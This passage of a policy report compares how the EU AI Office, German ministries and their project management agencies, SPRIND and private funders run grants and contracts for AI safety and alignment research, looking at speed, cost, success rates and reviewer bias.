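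These are contracts, not grants. Lot 3 comes closest to alignment because it concerns systems that deceive people or become hard to control, but it pays for ways to detect such behaviour. A researcher with an idea for preventing it would have to look for a grant. Good tests can still help alignment research, since it is difficult to show that a training method works without measuring the behaviour it is supposed to change.

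The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). A month before the deadline, SamuelK warned on LessWrong that AI safety organisations were not applying for EU tenders, so the same consultants, who had good paperwork but little knowledge of AI, kept winning them. He worked for a company that helps bidders and stood to gain from more of them, but the concern was plausible. He thought an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and any bidder would need to show at least one substantial earlier project.

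A consortium of specialists led by FAR.AI, the alignment non-profit that found Gemini promoting mass violence, won the weapons lot and will work on it for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. The consortium has three subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

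The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Work began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it knew the rules and the client. This experience was useful, but it also gave Technopolis an advantage over newcomers. Two results are too few to show whether SamuelK was right, but they suggest that specialists can win when they bid.

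Technopolis started in January, so the Commission took at most about 23 weeks from the deadline to the first meeting on that lot, which is fairly quick for a formal European tender. FAR.AI and Technopolis both announced their success in early February, so the weapons lot may have taken several weeks longer.

The budgets are modest. The weapons lot provides €600,000 a year for six organisations, an average of €100,000 each. Founders Pledge's grant to FAR.AI, which also pays for evaluations for the AI Office, equals about two-thirds of the whole consortium's annual fee at late-2026 exchange rates. A private donor is therefore paying for some of the evidence that a public regulator will use. This may improve the tests, but the regulator should know who paid for each one.

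There are also few specialists. SecureBio (2026) already had a contract for biological evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments that hire the same organisations can share methods and costs, and companies face more consistent tests, but those governments may also overlook the same problems.

The tender avoids two of the mistakes in the Leonardo contract. It divides the work into six lots, so one bad contractor cannot hold up everything, and the contractors advise on risks without deciding which companies to act against. But the AI Office has to understand a test well enough to notice when it is wrong, and to defend the result against a company with hundreds of researchers. The Office has also been recruiting its own staff, and the European Commission (2026) invited applications by 8 September for contract posts in Brussels. These posts are temporary,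 so some of the people who learn to judge the contractors' work may leave around the time the tendered contracts end in 2028.

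## Germany: ministries that hire project management agencies

German federal ministries still hire outside managers for their grants, as the Commission did before the Leonardo scandal. These project management agencies, or Projektträger, run a programme from the first enquiry to the last report. In 2011 the federal government told Green members of parliament that it knew of no other EU country that managed research grants this way (Bundesregierung, *Projektträger in der Wissenschafts-, Forschungs- und Innovationspolitik*, 2011).

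In April 2024 the research ministry was funding 27,444 projects under 25 programmes, according to the Bundesregierung's answers in *Ausgestaltung und Administration der Projektförderung des Bundes* (2024). The ministry has about 1,400 posts in total, and its staff also look after universities, student support and the big research institutes.

### From the programme to the final report

The ministry first writes a programme that sets the aims for a field, then publishes calls on particular subjects. In 2023 the research ministry had 766 of these calls running.

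The ministry then advertises the job of running the programme, usually across the whole EU. Federal ministries published 65 such tenders between December 2021 and June 2024. The economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie) sought a manager for a transport research programme in *Projektträgerschaft zur fachlichen und administrativen Umsetzung des Förderprogramms „DNS der zukunftsfähigen Mobilität“* (2026). Some contracts cover a single call and others a whole field, such as the research ministry's tender for all "research for digitalisation and innovation", listed on FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information site.

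The tender to manage DATIpilot, a scheme for getting research into practical use, took 110 days from advertisement to the start of work. The research ministry advertised the contract on 12 January 2024 and accepted bids until 21 February. Project Management Jülich made the best-value offer of the four bidders, won on 23 April and started on 1 May. The ministry had already published the call for applications in 2023, so a tender need not delay applicants if somebody can deal with them in the meantime.

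The agency then advises applicants, checks and assesses their proposals, and monitors the projects that receive funding. DLR Projektträger, which does this for the health ministry, tells applicants that it will work with them from the application to the end of the funding. A researcher may therefore deal almost entirely with the agency, although the ministry chose the subject and provides the money.

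### Who may award a grant

In Germany a federal grant normally takes the form of an official decision, which only a public authority can issue. Section 44 of the Federal Budget Code lets a ministry give this power to a private organisation that agrees to take it on. The organisation is then "beliehen" and can decide on grants and issue them in its own name, within technical and legal limits that the ministry sets. Without this power, it can only prepare the decision for someone else to take.

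The research ministry's agencies can award grants themselves, according to German auditors in a report published by INTOSAI (2020), the international organisation of public audit offices. The health ministry's agencies handle proposals and projects but cannot award grants. The ministry publishes the calls, and the Federal Office of Administration manages the money. DLR Projektträger, Jülich and VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik work for both ministries, so they can award grants for the research ministry but only prepare them for the health ministry.

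The power to approve grants speeds up the process because the organisation that judges a proposal can also approve it. The ministry still writes the call and so sets the direction of research. On paper, then, a Projektträger resembles an executive agency of the European Commission and mainly solves a shortage of staff. In practice, an agency that has managed a field's grants for 20 years may know much more about the field than the officials who write the calls, and critics have worried mainly about this.

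### Seven agencies and what they cost

Seven agencies manage the research ministry's project grants between them. By 12 June 2024 the ministry had approved the following sums for that year in their areas.

| Agency | Part of | Grants approved for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Management Jülich | Jülich research centre | €1,028 million |
| VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik | Separate company | €1,007 million |
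| DLR Projektträger | German Aerospace Center | €904 million |
| VDI Technologiezentrum | Separate company | €490 million |
| Project Management Karlsruhe | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | €204 million |
| Projektträger DESY | DESY, a particle accelerator centre | €104 million |
| Projektträger GRS | GRS, a nuclear safety organisation | €7 million |

The three largest agencies handle nearly four-fifths of the total. Four of the seven belong to research centres whose scientists may want grants from the programmes their colleagues manage. Rules can keep the two groups apart, as ARIA's do for its board members, but a separate company doesn't have this problem.

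The detailed figures on running costs are old. The research ministry paid its agencies €62 million in 2005, or 4.93% of what the programmes cost, and €81 million in 2010, or 3.85%. These percentages imply that the programmes grew by about two-thirds while the agencies' bills grew by less than a third. The economics ministry paid a smaller share, 2.8% in 2010.

In 2010 the agencies had the equivalent of 747 full-time staff on the research ministry's programmes, twice as many as the 372 people in the ministry responsible for its research budget. If the ministry's people cost as much as the agencies' staff, including them would raise the running cost share to just under 6%. That is probably too high for project grants alone, because the 372 also handled funding for research institutes.

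These numbers are hard to update. When members of the parliament elected in 2017 asked what it cost to administer all federal funding programmes, the federal government answered that it could not give an estimate. A ministry that does not know what its present arrangements cost cannot tell whether a new agency would be cheaper. The economics ministry does compare the options before it starts a programme, as federal budget rules require.

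### Who holds the knowledge

In 2010 EFI, a commission of experts that advises the government on research and innovation, found that programmes were often simply continued and could run for decades. It partly blamed the structure that had grown up around ministries, project management agencies and research institutes for the lack of a consistent change of strategy in innovation policy. A study written for the commission also warned that strategic knowledge could become concentrated in the agencies.

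In 2011, Green members of parliament asked about the agencies' commercial interest in keeping programmes going and their role in evaluating those programmes. An agency earns money for as long as its programme lasts, so it has little reason to advise the ministry to end it. ARIA's fixed terms for programme directors are meant to create the opposite incentive.

The federal government replied that the agencies had proved their worth, that they only supported evaluations and did not carry them out, and that their commercial interests did not guide its funding policy. It pointed out that the warning about concentrated knowledge came from an outside study and not from the commission itself, and said that a clear division of tasks prevented any conflict. That answer is weak, because dividing the tasks is how knowledge becomes concentrated. The government also conceded that the ministry's own staffing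 was "rather tight".

The ministry had a better argument for keeping agencies under contract. It had considered replacing them with a permanent public agency but decided against this because it chose its grant recipients by competition and thought it sensible to choose its managers the same way. A contract can also end, as the Commission's with Agenor eventually did, whereas a public agency is harder to close.

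The argument depends on real competition, and there is little evidence of it. The research ministry used to appoint its agencies without a full tender. It moved to open competition from 2012, mainly because European court rulings required it, with about 50 contracts worth an estimated €104 million due for tender. The economics ministry had made the same change in 2007. By 2011 it had awarded contracts worth about €79 million, and only one, worth €2.3 million, had gone to a different agency, which already worked for the ministry. In every other case the existing agency won or was the only bidder. The research ministry had eight agencies before its change and seven in 2024.

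Incumbents may keep winning because they are good. They have the staff, the software and years of contact with the researchers, and a newcomer would have to build all this before it could make a credible bid. But this weakens the threat of losing the contract. The economics ministry negotiated bids for two parts of a scheme for small firms down by almost €1 million a year, but bidders who expect to negotiate may ask for more at first. The government admitted that it could not calculate how much competition had saved.

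Some ministries commission work without a tender. The environment ministry gives much of its work to ZUG, a non-profit company that it can commission directly because the company counts as part of the government. ZUG's staff grew from 423 in 2021 to 886 in 2024. The government said that ZUG brings together, in a flexible form, work that need not be done inside a ministry. Officials keep more control over an organisation like ZUG than over an outside contractor, but it faces even less competition.

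### Rules that follow the applicants

Even when an agency does its job well, applicants' demand can determine how the money is distributed. In an audit of the federal aviation research programme, the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's Federal Court of Auditors, found that the economics ministry set the budget for each funding area by dividing the total that applicants had requested by a fixed "oversubscription factor", rather than deriving it from the programme's goals.

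If the factor is four, and companies ask for €200 million for engines and €40 million for cutting noise, engines get €50 million and noise gets €10 million, however urgent the noise problem is. The ministry replied that every project had to contribute to the programme's goals, and that its officials and the agency looked critically at the initial split. The auditors thought this did not answer their criticism. Such a rule would be especially harmful in alignment, where established fields could submit many more proposals than a new and neglected one.

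Applicants have complained more about paperwork and confusion than about bias. In the preamble to their questions in the Bundesregierung's *Effizienz und Strukturen von Förderprogrammen in Deutschland* (2025), the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, described the funding system as opaque, burdensome and inefficient. They blamed the number of programmes at every level of government, a problem that would exist whoever ran them. In 2024 the research ministry said DATIpilot had shown the need for help "outside the traditional structures", and it planned a separate agency for this kind of funding. The admission is notable because the ministry had just hired a Projektträger for the pilot, although it concerned advice for applicants more than the selection of projects.

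The agencies are not to blame for every delay. The research ministry planned to spend €5.1 billion on project grants in 2024 but spent €4.7 billion. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025), an audit of the ministry's budget, parliament requires the ministry to save a lump sum during the year, set at €431 million in the draft budget for 2026. Project grants regularly bear the largest share of these savings because the ministry cannot easily cut its long-term agreements with research institutes and the German states. A new alignment programme would be among the easiest things to postpone.

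### SPRIND, the agency that needed a law

Germany also has an agency closer to ARIA, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND), which dates from 2019 and looks for inventions that could create new markets. It has never hired a Projektträger. By the end of 2022 it had received 408 proposals and dealt with 319, of which it kept 30 for further work.

SPRIND is a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Such a company can hire and sign contracts more freely than a ministry, but it cannot award public grants unless it is given that power. SPRIND therefore supported promising projects by founding subsidiaries, which received loans from the federal government. It had seven at the end of 2022. Because the federal government owned SPRIND and supplied the loans, federal budget rules applied, and SPRIND needed ministries to approve important steps such as founding a company.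 These approvals could delay a project even when SPRIND had chosen the inventor quickly.

The SPRIND Freedom Act, in force since the end of December 2023, was meant to loosen these ties. It gave SPRIND the power to award funding itself, much as section 44 does for some Projektträger. It also let SPRIND use more kinds of finance, including direct stakes in companies, and made it easier to carry money over from one year to the next.

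SPRIND's early results are hard to judge. The Bundesrechnungshof reported that the money SPRIND had received but not yet used rose by 11.6% during 2024, and it told the research ministry to watch the growth critically. The ministry answered that SPRIND had kept within its legal limits. The rise could mean that SPRIND is slow to find projects worth funding, but an agency that waits for good projects should also build up some reserves, and ARIA too spends less than its limit.

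The law made it easier for SPRIND to act without ministers, but they can still influence what it does, and they decide how much money it gets and which ministry oversees it. In July 2024 the research ministry handed it a digital platform for education and paid it a fixed price to develop the platform further. This may be a sensible use of a flexible organisation, but it is ordinary contract work rather than the pursuit of breakthrough inventions. In May 2025 the new chancellor moved responsibility for SPRIND from the economics ministry to the research ministry.

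### German money for safe AI

Germany pays for a lot of AI research, but its published budgets don't show how much of it concerns alignment. None of the 25 programmes the research ministry listed in 2024 has AI in its title. The closest to alignment is probably the IT security research programme, which had committed €475 million to 723 projects, an average of about €660,000 each. It easily covers research on making AI systems harder to attack, but is less suited to research on whether a capable system will do what its users intend.

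The 2026 draft budget has a line for innovative software and AI. The ministry classes it and six other lines, worth €963 million in total, as spending to protect IT systems. The German constitution exempts part of the country's security spending from its limit on borrowing. The Bundesrechnungshof doubts that the exemption applies here, because the same group of lines used to have a title about new technologies and aimed to strengthen the economy. A call for proposals on safe AI would fit the ministry's classification better than most general AI research does, so the ministry might find it easier to defend.

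The largest steady payment for AI research that the auditors examined does not go through the project management agencies. Five AI centres, including ones in Berlin, Munich and Tübingen, receive €50 million a year, and the states that host them must cover half the cost. The federal government turned their project grants into permanent funding in 2022. The money goes to a coordinating university, which passes some of it on to its partners as project grants.

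The auditors found that this left different partners under different rules and made it unclear who was responsible for what. Nobody had a full list of the people working at a centre, because they are employees of the universities. The states provided part of their half in kind, for example by counting staff costs, and it was partly unclear how much they were adding. The ministry compared the costs of different arrangements only after signing the agreement with the states, and left some options out. Researchers at these centres can work on alignment if they want to, but the federal government would struggle to find out how many do.

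If the research ministry set aside €20 million for a dedicated three-year alignment programme and hired a Projektträger to run it, the agency would earn €770,000 at the 2010 rate of 3.85%. At 2010 costs, that would pay for about seven person-years of work, or a little over two full-time staff for the life of the programme. The agency could start within four months if the tender went as fast as DATIpilot's, or sooner if an existing contract covered the subject.

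Agencies have run small programmes with teams of that size. In 2010 one of them managed nuclear safety research for the ministry with 2.2 posts. But two people could not judge hundreds of outlines themselves, as AISI's researchers did, so they would need outside reviewers. The ministry would also need somebody who could tell whether the call covered the right research. The system provides good administration at a low price, but the ministry would have to find knowledge of alignment elsewhere.

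A new institute might supply some of it. On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to found an AI Safety and Security Institute to assess the risks of AI and examine whether the law is ready for a crisis (Die Zeit, *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). It officially opened in Berlin at the end of August (Rhein-Zeitung, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026). For now it is only a "virtual" institution that draws on staff at the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026).

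The government wants the institute to provide technical expertise, evaluate advanced models and share its findings with companies and the public. Proposals from outside government would add research on loss of control over AI systems, mainly to support those evaluations. None of these tasks requires it to give grants, but it could help the research ministry write a call for alignment research, which a Projektträger would run. That would resemble the partnership between AISI and ARIA that Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended for Britain, except that a contractor would manage the grants.

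Its usefulness to a funder will depend on whether it can hire alignment researchers, which depends partly on its legal form. The government has not settled that form. Pralle and colleagues discuss making it a federally owned GmbH, with pay and flexibility in mind. SPRIND was a GmbH from the beginning and still needed an act of parliament to free it from the ministries, so the rules in the new company's founding documents would matter at least as much as its legal form.

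## Speed and running costs compared

Funders can report very different speeds for the same grant because they measure between different dates. Five dates matter to a researcher: when the call opens, when it closes, when the funder decides, when both sides sign the agreement, and when the first payment arrives. Time to grant covers only the time from the closing date to the signature, so it leaves out the weeks applicants spend writing and the wait for the first payment.

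### One round on several clocks

How long the first round of the Alignment Project took depends a lot on which dates are used. The planned figures below come from the timetable on the fund's website. The last two rows end on 20 February 2026, when the UK government announced the first grants.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Call opens to call closes | 42 |
| Call opens to decision | 98–112 planned |
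| Call closes to decision | 56–70 planned |
| Call closes to signature | 63–77 planned |
| Call closes to first payment | 107–122 planned, at the earliest |
| Call closes to public announcement | 163 |
| Call opens to public announcement | 205 |

The length of the process depends on how it is measured. AISI planned to decide within 70 days of the deadline, but for an applicant who began writing on the first day, the awards took 205 days. The planned signature date is also uncertain, because the website gave grantees one week to sign and AISI's guidance for applicants gave them two. The latest date was therefore either 77 or 84 days after the deadline.

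Other funders use different intervals. The EU counts from the closing date to the signature. CIFAR's public dates only allow a count from the closing date to the announcement. Coefficient Giving counts from its first conversation with a future grantee, which has no equivalent in an open competition. Official registers don't always give usable dates either. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's list of public contracts, gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the work for AISI's Challenge Fund, presumably as a placeholder.

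### The cases side by side

The next table adds two funders. The European Research Executive Agency is the largest of the EU's six executive agencies and runs fellowships and collaborative research under Horizon Europe. Fast Grants was a private programme that began paying for COVID-19 research in April 2020. "Unknown" means no comparable figure was found, though the funder may have one.

| Funder or programme | Speed | Award size | Success rate | Running cost share |
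|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (AISI) | 63–77 days to signature planned; 163 to announcement | £50,000 to £1 million | About 7% | Unknown |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Unknown | £220,000–350,000 expected average in the first call | Unknown | 16% of spending, for all of ARIA |
| CIFAR's AI safety programme | 134 days from close to announcement, in one call | C$100,000 to C$700,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
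| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Unknown | About $1 million on average | Unknown | Unknown |
| European Research Executive Agency | 211 days to signature in 2024 | €1.4 million on average | About 17% | 2.6% |
| German research ministry's project management agencies | Unknown | About €660,000 on average in IT security | Unknown | 3.85% in 2010 |
| Fast Grants | 2 to 14 days to decision | About $190,000 on average | About 4% | Under 3% |
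| Coefficient Giving | 12 days and six weeks to approval, for two grants | $10 million and up to $160 million | No open call | Unknown |

The table has the most gaps for the alignment programmes, which a ministry would most want to compare. Even so, AISI was probably faster than the European agency. If AISI's grantees had signed by the day of the announcement, the Alignment Project took at most 163 days from the close of applications to signature, against 211 for the agency. AISI was a new unit in a ministry, running its largest fund for the first time, while the agency was a specialised body with more than 900 staff. The comparison favours AISI a little, because it had 60 grants to prepare and the agency signed 2,244 that year.

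The European agency is fast by EU standards. According to the European Commission's *Study supporting the evaluation of the EU Executive Agencies* (2026), it signed 97.5% of its 2024 grants within the target time, which is 245 days (about eight months) for Horizon Europe. Science|Business reports that grants across Horizon Europe take 273 days on average, 23 days more than under the previous programme despite simplifications, and that nearly six in ten miss the target.

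Success rates depend mostly on demand. Horizon Europe attracted 148,884 eligible proposals between 2021 and 2025 and had selected 21,329 by January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). Its success rate was about 14%, twice the Alignment Project's.

### Why the cost shares mislead

The European agency's 2.6% excludes the cost of two services, one that recruits and pays expert reviewers and one that checks applicants' legal and financial status. Including them raises the share to about 3.3%, which is a little too high because both services also work for other EU bodies. ARIA's 16% includes its programme directors' scientific work, which the European agency leaves to the Commission and outside experts.

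Award size matters even more. In 2024 the European agency spent €85 million on administration, apart from those two services, and had 7,686 projects running. That is about €11,000 per project per year, which would be 11% of a one-year grant of €100,000 but only about 2% of one of €500,000. A funder that gives small grants, as CIFAR does, will therefore look wasteful beside one that gives large grants, even if its staff are just as efficient.

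The study also estimates that the European agency saved €183 million between 2021 and 2024, compared with running the same programmes inside the Commission. The in-house figure is modelled on the assumption that the Commission would need 10% more people than the agency and would fill 70% of the posts with its more expensive category of staff, against 25% at the agency. The agency is probably cheaper, since the assumption about salaries is realistic, but the evaluators did not observe the saving.

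A low share can also come from overwork. The agency's own measure of workload was 14% higher in 2024 than in 2021, and only 41% of its staff said they were confident about their professional future. The evaluators note that overwork can distort judgements of efficiency. If a ministry pays an intermediary as little as possible, the intermediary's experienced staff may leave.

### The time that applicants and reviewers give

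Running cost shares do not include the hours that applicants spend on their proposals. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, according to *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, an article by the programme's founders published by the venture capital firm a16z. The respondents were mostly successful American biomedical scientists estimating their own time, so the figure may not hold for mathematicians or computer scientists. Science|Business reports that 44% of applicants to Horizon Europe told the Commission's evaluators that their application costs were disproportionate.

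The burden continues after the award. Grantees of the European agency estimated project coordination, including financial reporting and dealing with partners, at around 20–30%, and disagreed about whether that was proportionate.

Neither survey measures hours per proposal, but a rough calculation shows how much the design of a call affects applicants' costs. AISI first asked for a short outline, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. If an outline takes two working days and a full proposal takes 15, the 800 outlines and 101 full proposals took about 3,100 days, or 14 years of one person's work. At £100,000 a year, that is £1.4 million, or 5% of the money awarded. If all 800 teams had written full proposals, the cost would have been about £5.5 million, or 20%.

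In the first call of Safeguarded AI, by contrast, ARIA dropped the short concept paper that usually starts its process and gave applicants longer to write a full proposal. This saves the funder a round of reviewing and adds little work for applicants when few people apply. The call was for theorists who could state their hoped-for results as formal theorems, and ARIA expected to fund 10 to 16 of them. With 800 applicants, skipping the concept paper would have created a lot of extra work.

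A ministry that compares its own costs with a research council's should include the academics' unpaid reviewing hours in the council's costs. The EU, by contrast, pays its expert reviewers.

### Two funders that chose speed

Fast Grants is the best-documented attempt to do without most of this. Its founders wanted applications to take under 30 minutes and decisions to take no more than 48 hours, with payment a few days later. They launched about ten days after having the idea, expecting a few hundred applications at most, and received 4,000 in the first week. Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. They met the 48-hour target in the first round, but later rounds, which often required a closer look at earlier results, took up to two weeks.

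The low cost depended on an existing intermediary, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which hosted the programme for less than 3% of the money, partly because it already had systems for another quick grant scheme. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or between four and eight minutes for each of the more than 6,000 applications. They must have rejected most at a glance, but at least three people read each winning application. Applicants spent half an hour each, about 3,000 hours in total, which is less than two years of one person's work.

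Recipients valued the speed. In the founders' survey, 32% said the grant had brought their work forward by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. People who have just received money are likely to overstate its effects, and the founders thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually. They estimated that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner. For comparison, they cite a usual wait of 200 to 600 days for a decision at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

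Coefficient Giving sped up its grantmaking in 2026 because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also thinks new organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It shortened its investigations, dropped steps that caused delay, and cut approvals so that a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. These changes saved the most time on grants clearly above its funding bar. They also ease its staff shortage, because each grantmaker can handle more grants.

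It has not published an average time from before or after the change. Its 12-day example involved a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, whose ability nobody needed to check. An unknown researcher's application would presumably take longer.

AISI also began with speed in mind. It first called its Systemic AI Safety Grants programme *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* and expected to make about 20 awards. It had dropped "Fast" from the title by the time the call opened in October 2024.

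### Whether a quick choice is a worse one

The founders of Fast Grants doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They admitted that they had aimed to find promising projects quickly rather than to be perfect or fair, and they did not recommend 48 hours for every purpose. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups and funders, reports that some scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies, and that the young reviewers favoured applicants with prominent affiliations. The founders had not scored applicants' institutions, yet a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top 20. Reviewers with only a few minutes may rely on reputation without meaning to.

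The results of Fast Grants can't settle whether quick review chooses projects as well as slow review does. About 356 papers credit the programme, some of them highly cited, but good scientists publish good papers whoever funds them. A fair test would give the same applications to a quick panel and a slow one, fund some that only one panel chose, and compare the results years later.

Slow funders have little evidence that longer review picks better projects. The European agency reports that 96% of its projects under the previous research programme reached all or most of their objectives. This does not show that reviewers can predict which proposals will do best, because a measure on which nearly every project succeeds cannot distinguish excellent projects from adequate ones, and the agency has no results for the proposals it rejected. It upholds complaints about fewer than 0.5% of evaluations,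 but applicants can complain only about procedure. Only 57% of unsuccessful applicants in the evaluators' survey found the process clear and transparent, and a frequent comment was that the reports lacked insight or contradicted themselves.

A ministry therefore takes the least risk by cutting the time proposals spend waiting before it cuts the time reviewers spend reading them. Waiting six weeks for a panel to meet does not improve a proposal, but cutting an hour's reading to five minutes might make the assessment worse. Coefficient Giving seems to have cut both, and it will take years to find out whether cutting reading time was a mistake.

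### Delays that come with the institution

Some delays depend on who runs the fund, most plainly those caused by annual and multi-year budgets. The EU started Horizon Europe late, so calls bunched together, and in 2022 the research agency signed only 69% of its grants on time. The agency's staff numbers are also fixed in advance. After British researchers rejoined the programme, it received 56 extra posts in late spring 2024, could start recruiting only in the summer, and made many offers for early 2025. A private foundation with the same surge in applications could have started hiring immediately.

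Having several funders in one round adds delays. In the Alignment Project, each funder could score proposals separately and issue its own agreement, and companies went through extra checks. AISI also had to establish whether an applicant counted as an enterprise under subsidy law. Delegation can add a step at the start. The German research ministry, for example, took 110 days to hire a manager for DATIpilot.

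Any careful funder would face other delays, such as checking that an applicant legally exists, is solvent and is not a fraud. The AI Security Institute did this for every applicant, and a foundation has the same reasons to do it. The European agency does it centrally for the whole Commission and validated 7,435 organisations in 2024. A programme that joins an existing agency can therefore avoid building such a service.

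Universities cause delays too, because their research offices have to approve budgets, their ethics boards have to approve some studies, and new staff have to give notice at their current jobs. AISI told applicants to involve their research offices early, and decided case by case whether funding could start before ethical approval. Fast Grants could not shorten these delays. It funded several drug trials, but very few took place, typically because university review boards were slow even in a pandemic.

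The Alignment Project's shortest planned route, 107 days from the closing date to the first payment, can be divided up in the same way. AISI had 7 days to produce a shortlist, teams had 28 to write full proposals with their research sponsors, and the panel and the board had 21. Grantees then had 7 days to sign and 14 to start, and worked for a month before the first payment. The 28 days improved the projects, and any funder would need most of the signing and starting time. Only the final month comes clearly from the rule about paying in arrears, and that rule was flexible. AISI's Challenge Fund at first paid grantees only when they had finished. After about three months of complaints and suggestions, AISI switched to monthly payments to ease the pressure on small organisations.

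Whether a government runs grants itself or delegates them probably explains less of a normal delay than critics assume. It explains more of the serious delays, which happen when a budget is late, a ministry is reorganised or a partner has not yet agreed.

### What a few months cost

A four-month delay matters more in AI than in most sciences because it can change what is worth funding. ARIA cancelled its £18 million call for machine learning because companies' models had improved so much during the competition. A team that wrote its Alignment Project outline in August 2025 and won a one-year grant starting on 26 November would report its results in November 2026, about 16 months after the call opened. By then, any experiment in the outline would concern models more than a year old.

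A funder can weigh the harm from delay against the value of careful selection. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful panel takes four months longer than a quick one. If a project's results lose half their usefulness every year, they lose about 21% of their value during the wait, and the careful panel has to pick projects at least 26% better to make up for it. If they lose half their usefulness only every four years, projects 6% better are enough. Tests of particular models lose value at close to the faster rate, while a theorem about what any overseer can verify is closer to the slower one. A single fund could reasonably decide on small experiments within two weeks and send theory proposals to a panel.

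Figures on grant speed usually leave out the wait for a call to open. A researcher who had a good idea on 11 September 2025, the day after the Alignment Project closed, was still waiting for a second round in December 2026, and the AI Security Institute has named no date for one. A call open all year would have shortened that wait, even if each decision had taken as long as the European agency's 211 days, but a quicker panel would not have.

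## Expertise and capture compared

A funder that gives its reviewers less time relies more on what they already know. In alignment research, the people who know enough to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicant, and may hope to work next for the applicant or for an AI company with an interest in the results. A funder can exclude these people and lose their knowledge, or use them and accept some bias. The best measurement of this trade-off comes from medical research.

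### Better informed and more biased

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li found that reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise were at least as great as the harm from their bias. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail. It uses 93,558 applications for the NIH's standard research grant, which 36,785 scientists submitted between 1992 and 2005. About one in five applications succeeded.

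To detect bias, Li needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for this grant must do so much preliminary work beforehand that they often publish it even if they are turned down. Li counted later citations to articles that each applicant published on the same topic as the application within a year of the review. The grant could hardly have paid for work published so soon. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score did about equally well on this measure, which suggests that it didn't just reflect the effect of the money.

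Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so related applicants would do better even with a perfectly fair panel. To account for this, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH panels. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 13 temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence, partly because each typically writes the first assessment of eight to ten applications, against one or two for a temporary member. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants were otherwise very similar, so a difference in their success probably came from the influence of the related reviewers.

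Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% in relative terms, for example from 21.4% to about 22.1%. This was the same effect as improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of it was bias, because related applicants gained whatever their quality. But a related permanent member also made the panel over 50% more sensitive to application quality, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). In the draft, Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would lower the quality of the funded research, measured by citations and publications, by 2–3%. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, puts the loss at around 3%.

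The NIH already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers, former students and close colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li's result concerns reviewers who share an applicant's subject but have none of these ties. It is a reason not to extend recusal to everyone who works on similar questions, but it does not support relaxing the rules on friends, employers or money. Li told Kellogg Insight that overly strict rules deprive a panel of too much information. She also warned that scientists who expect bias against their field may put less effort into research and applications, an effect that her estimate of the net benefit does not include.

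Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, particularly for alignment research. If researchers fund their own favourite approach and then cite it heavily, the approach will look good on Li's measure. She acknowledged that this could make her underestimate bias. Closeness to a reviewer's expertise does not always help the applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Randomised studies of peer review are still scarce (Boudreau, 2026, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*).

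The size of the field matters too. The average NIH applicant had been cited by two of the 30 reviewers, so excluding those two would still have left 28, many of them competent in nearby subjects. In alignment, excluding everyone who had cited the applicant might leave nobody who could follow the proposal. But a panel made up entirely of reviewers who had cited the applicant would have nobody to question an enthusiasm they all shared. Both the value of expertise and the danger of bias are therefore probably larger in alignment than in medicine, and Li's study cannot show which increases more.

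### Where the experts sit and what they earn

The models keep their experts in different places, so they also lose them in different ways.

| Model and case | Who judges the science | Pay | What happened, or could happen, when they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry unit (AISI) | Its own researchers, some on short terms | Below the private sector | The fund lapsed |
| Arm's-length agency (ARIA) | A programme director, with outside evaluators | £140,000 or more for about a quarter of all staff | A colleague took over the programme |
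| Charity (CIFAR) | Academics and outside experts | Mostly university salaries | The charity can replace them one by one |
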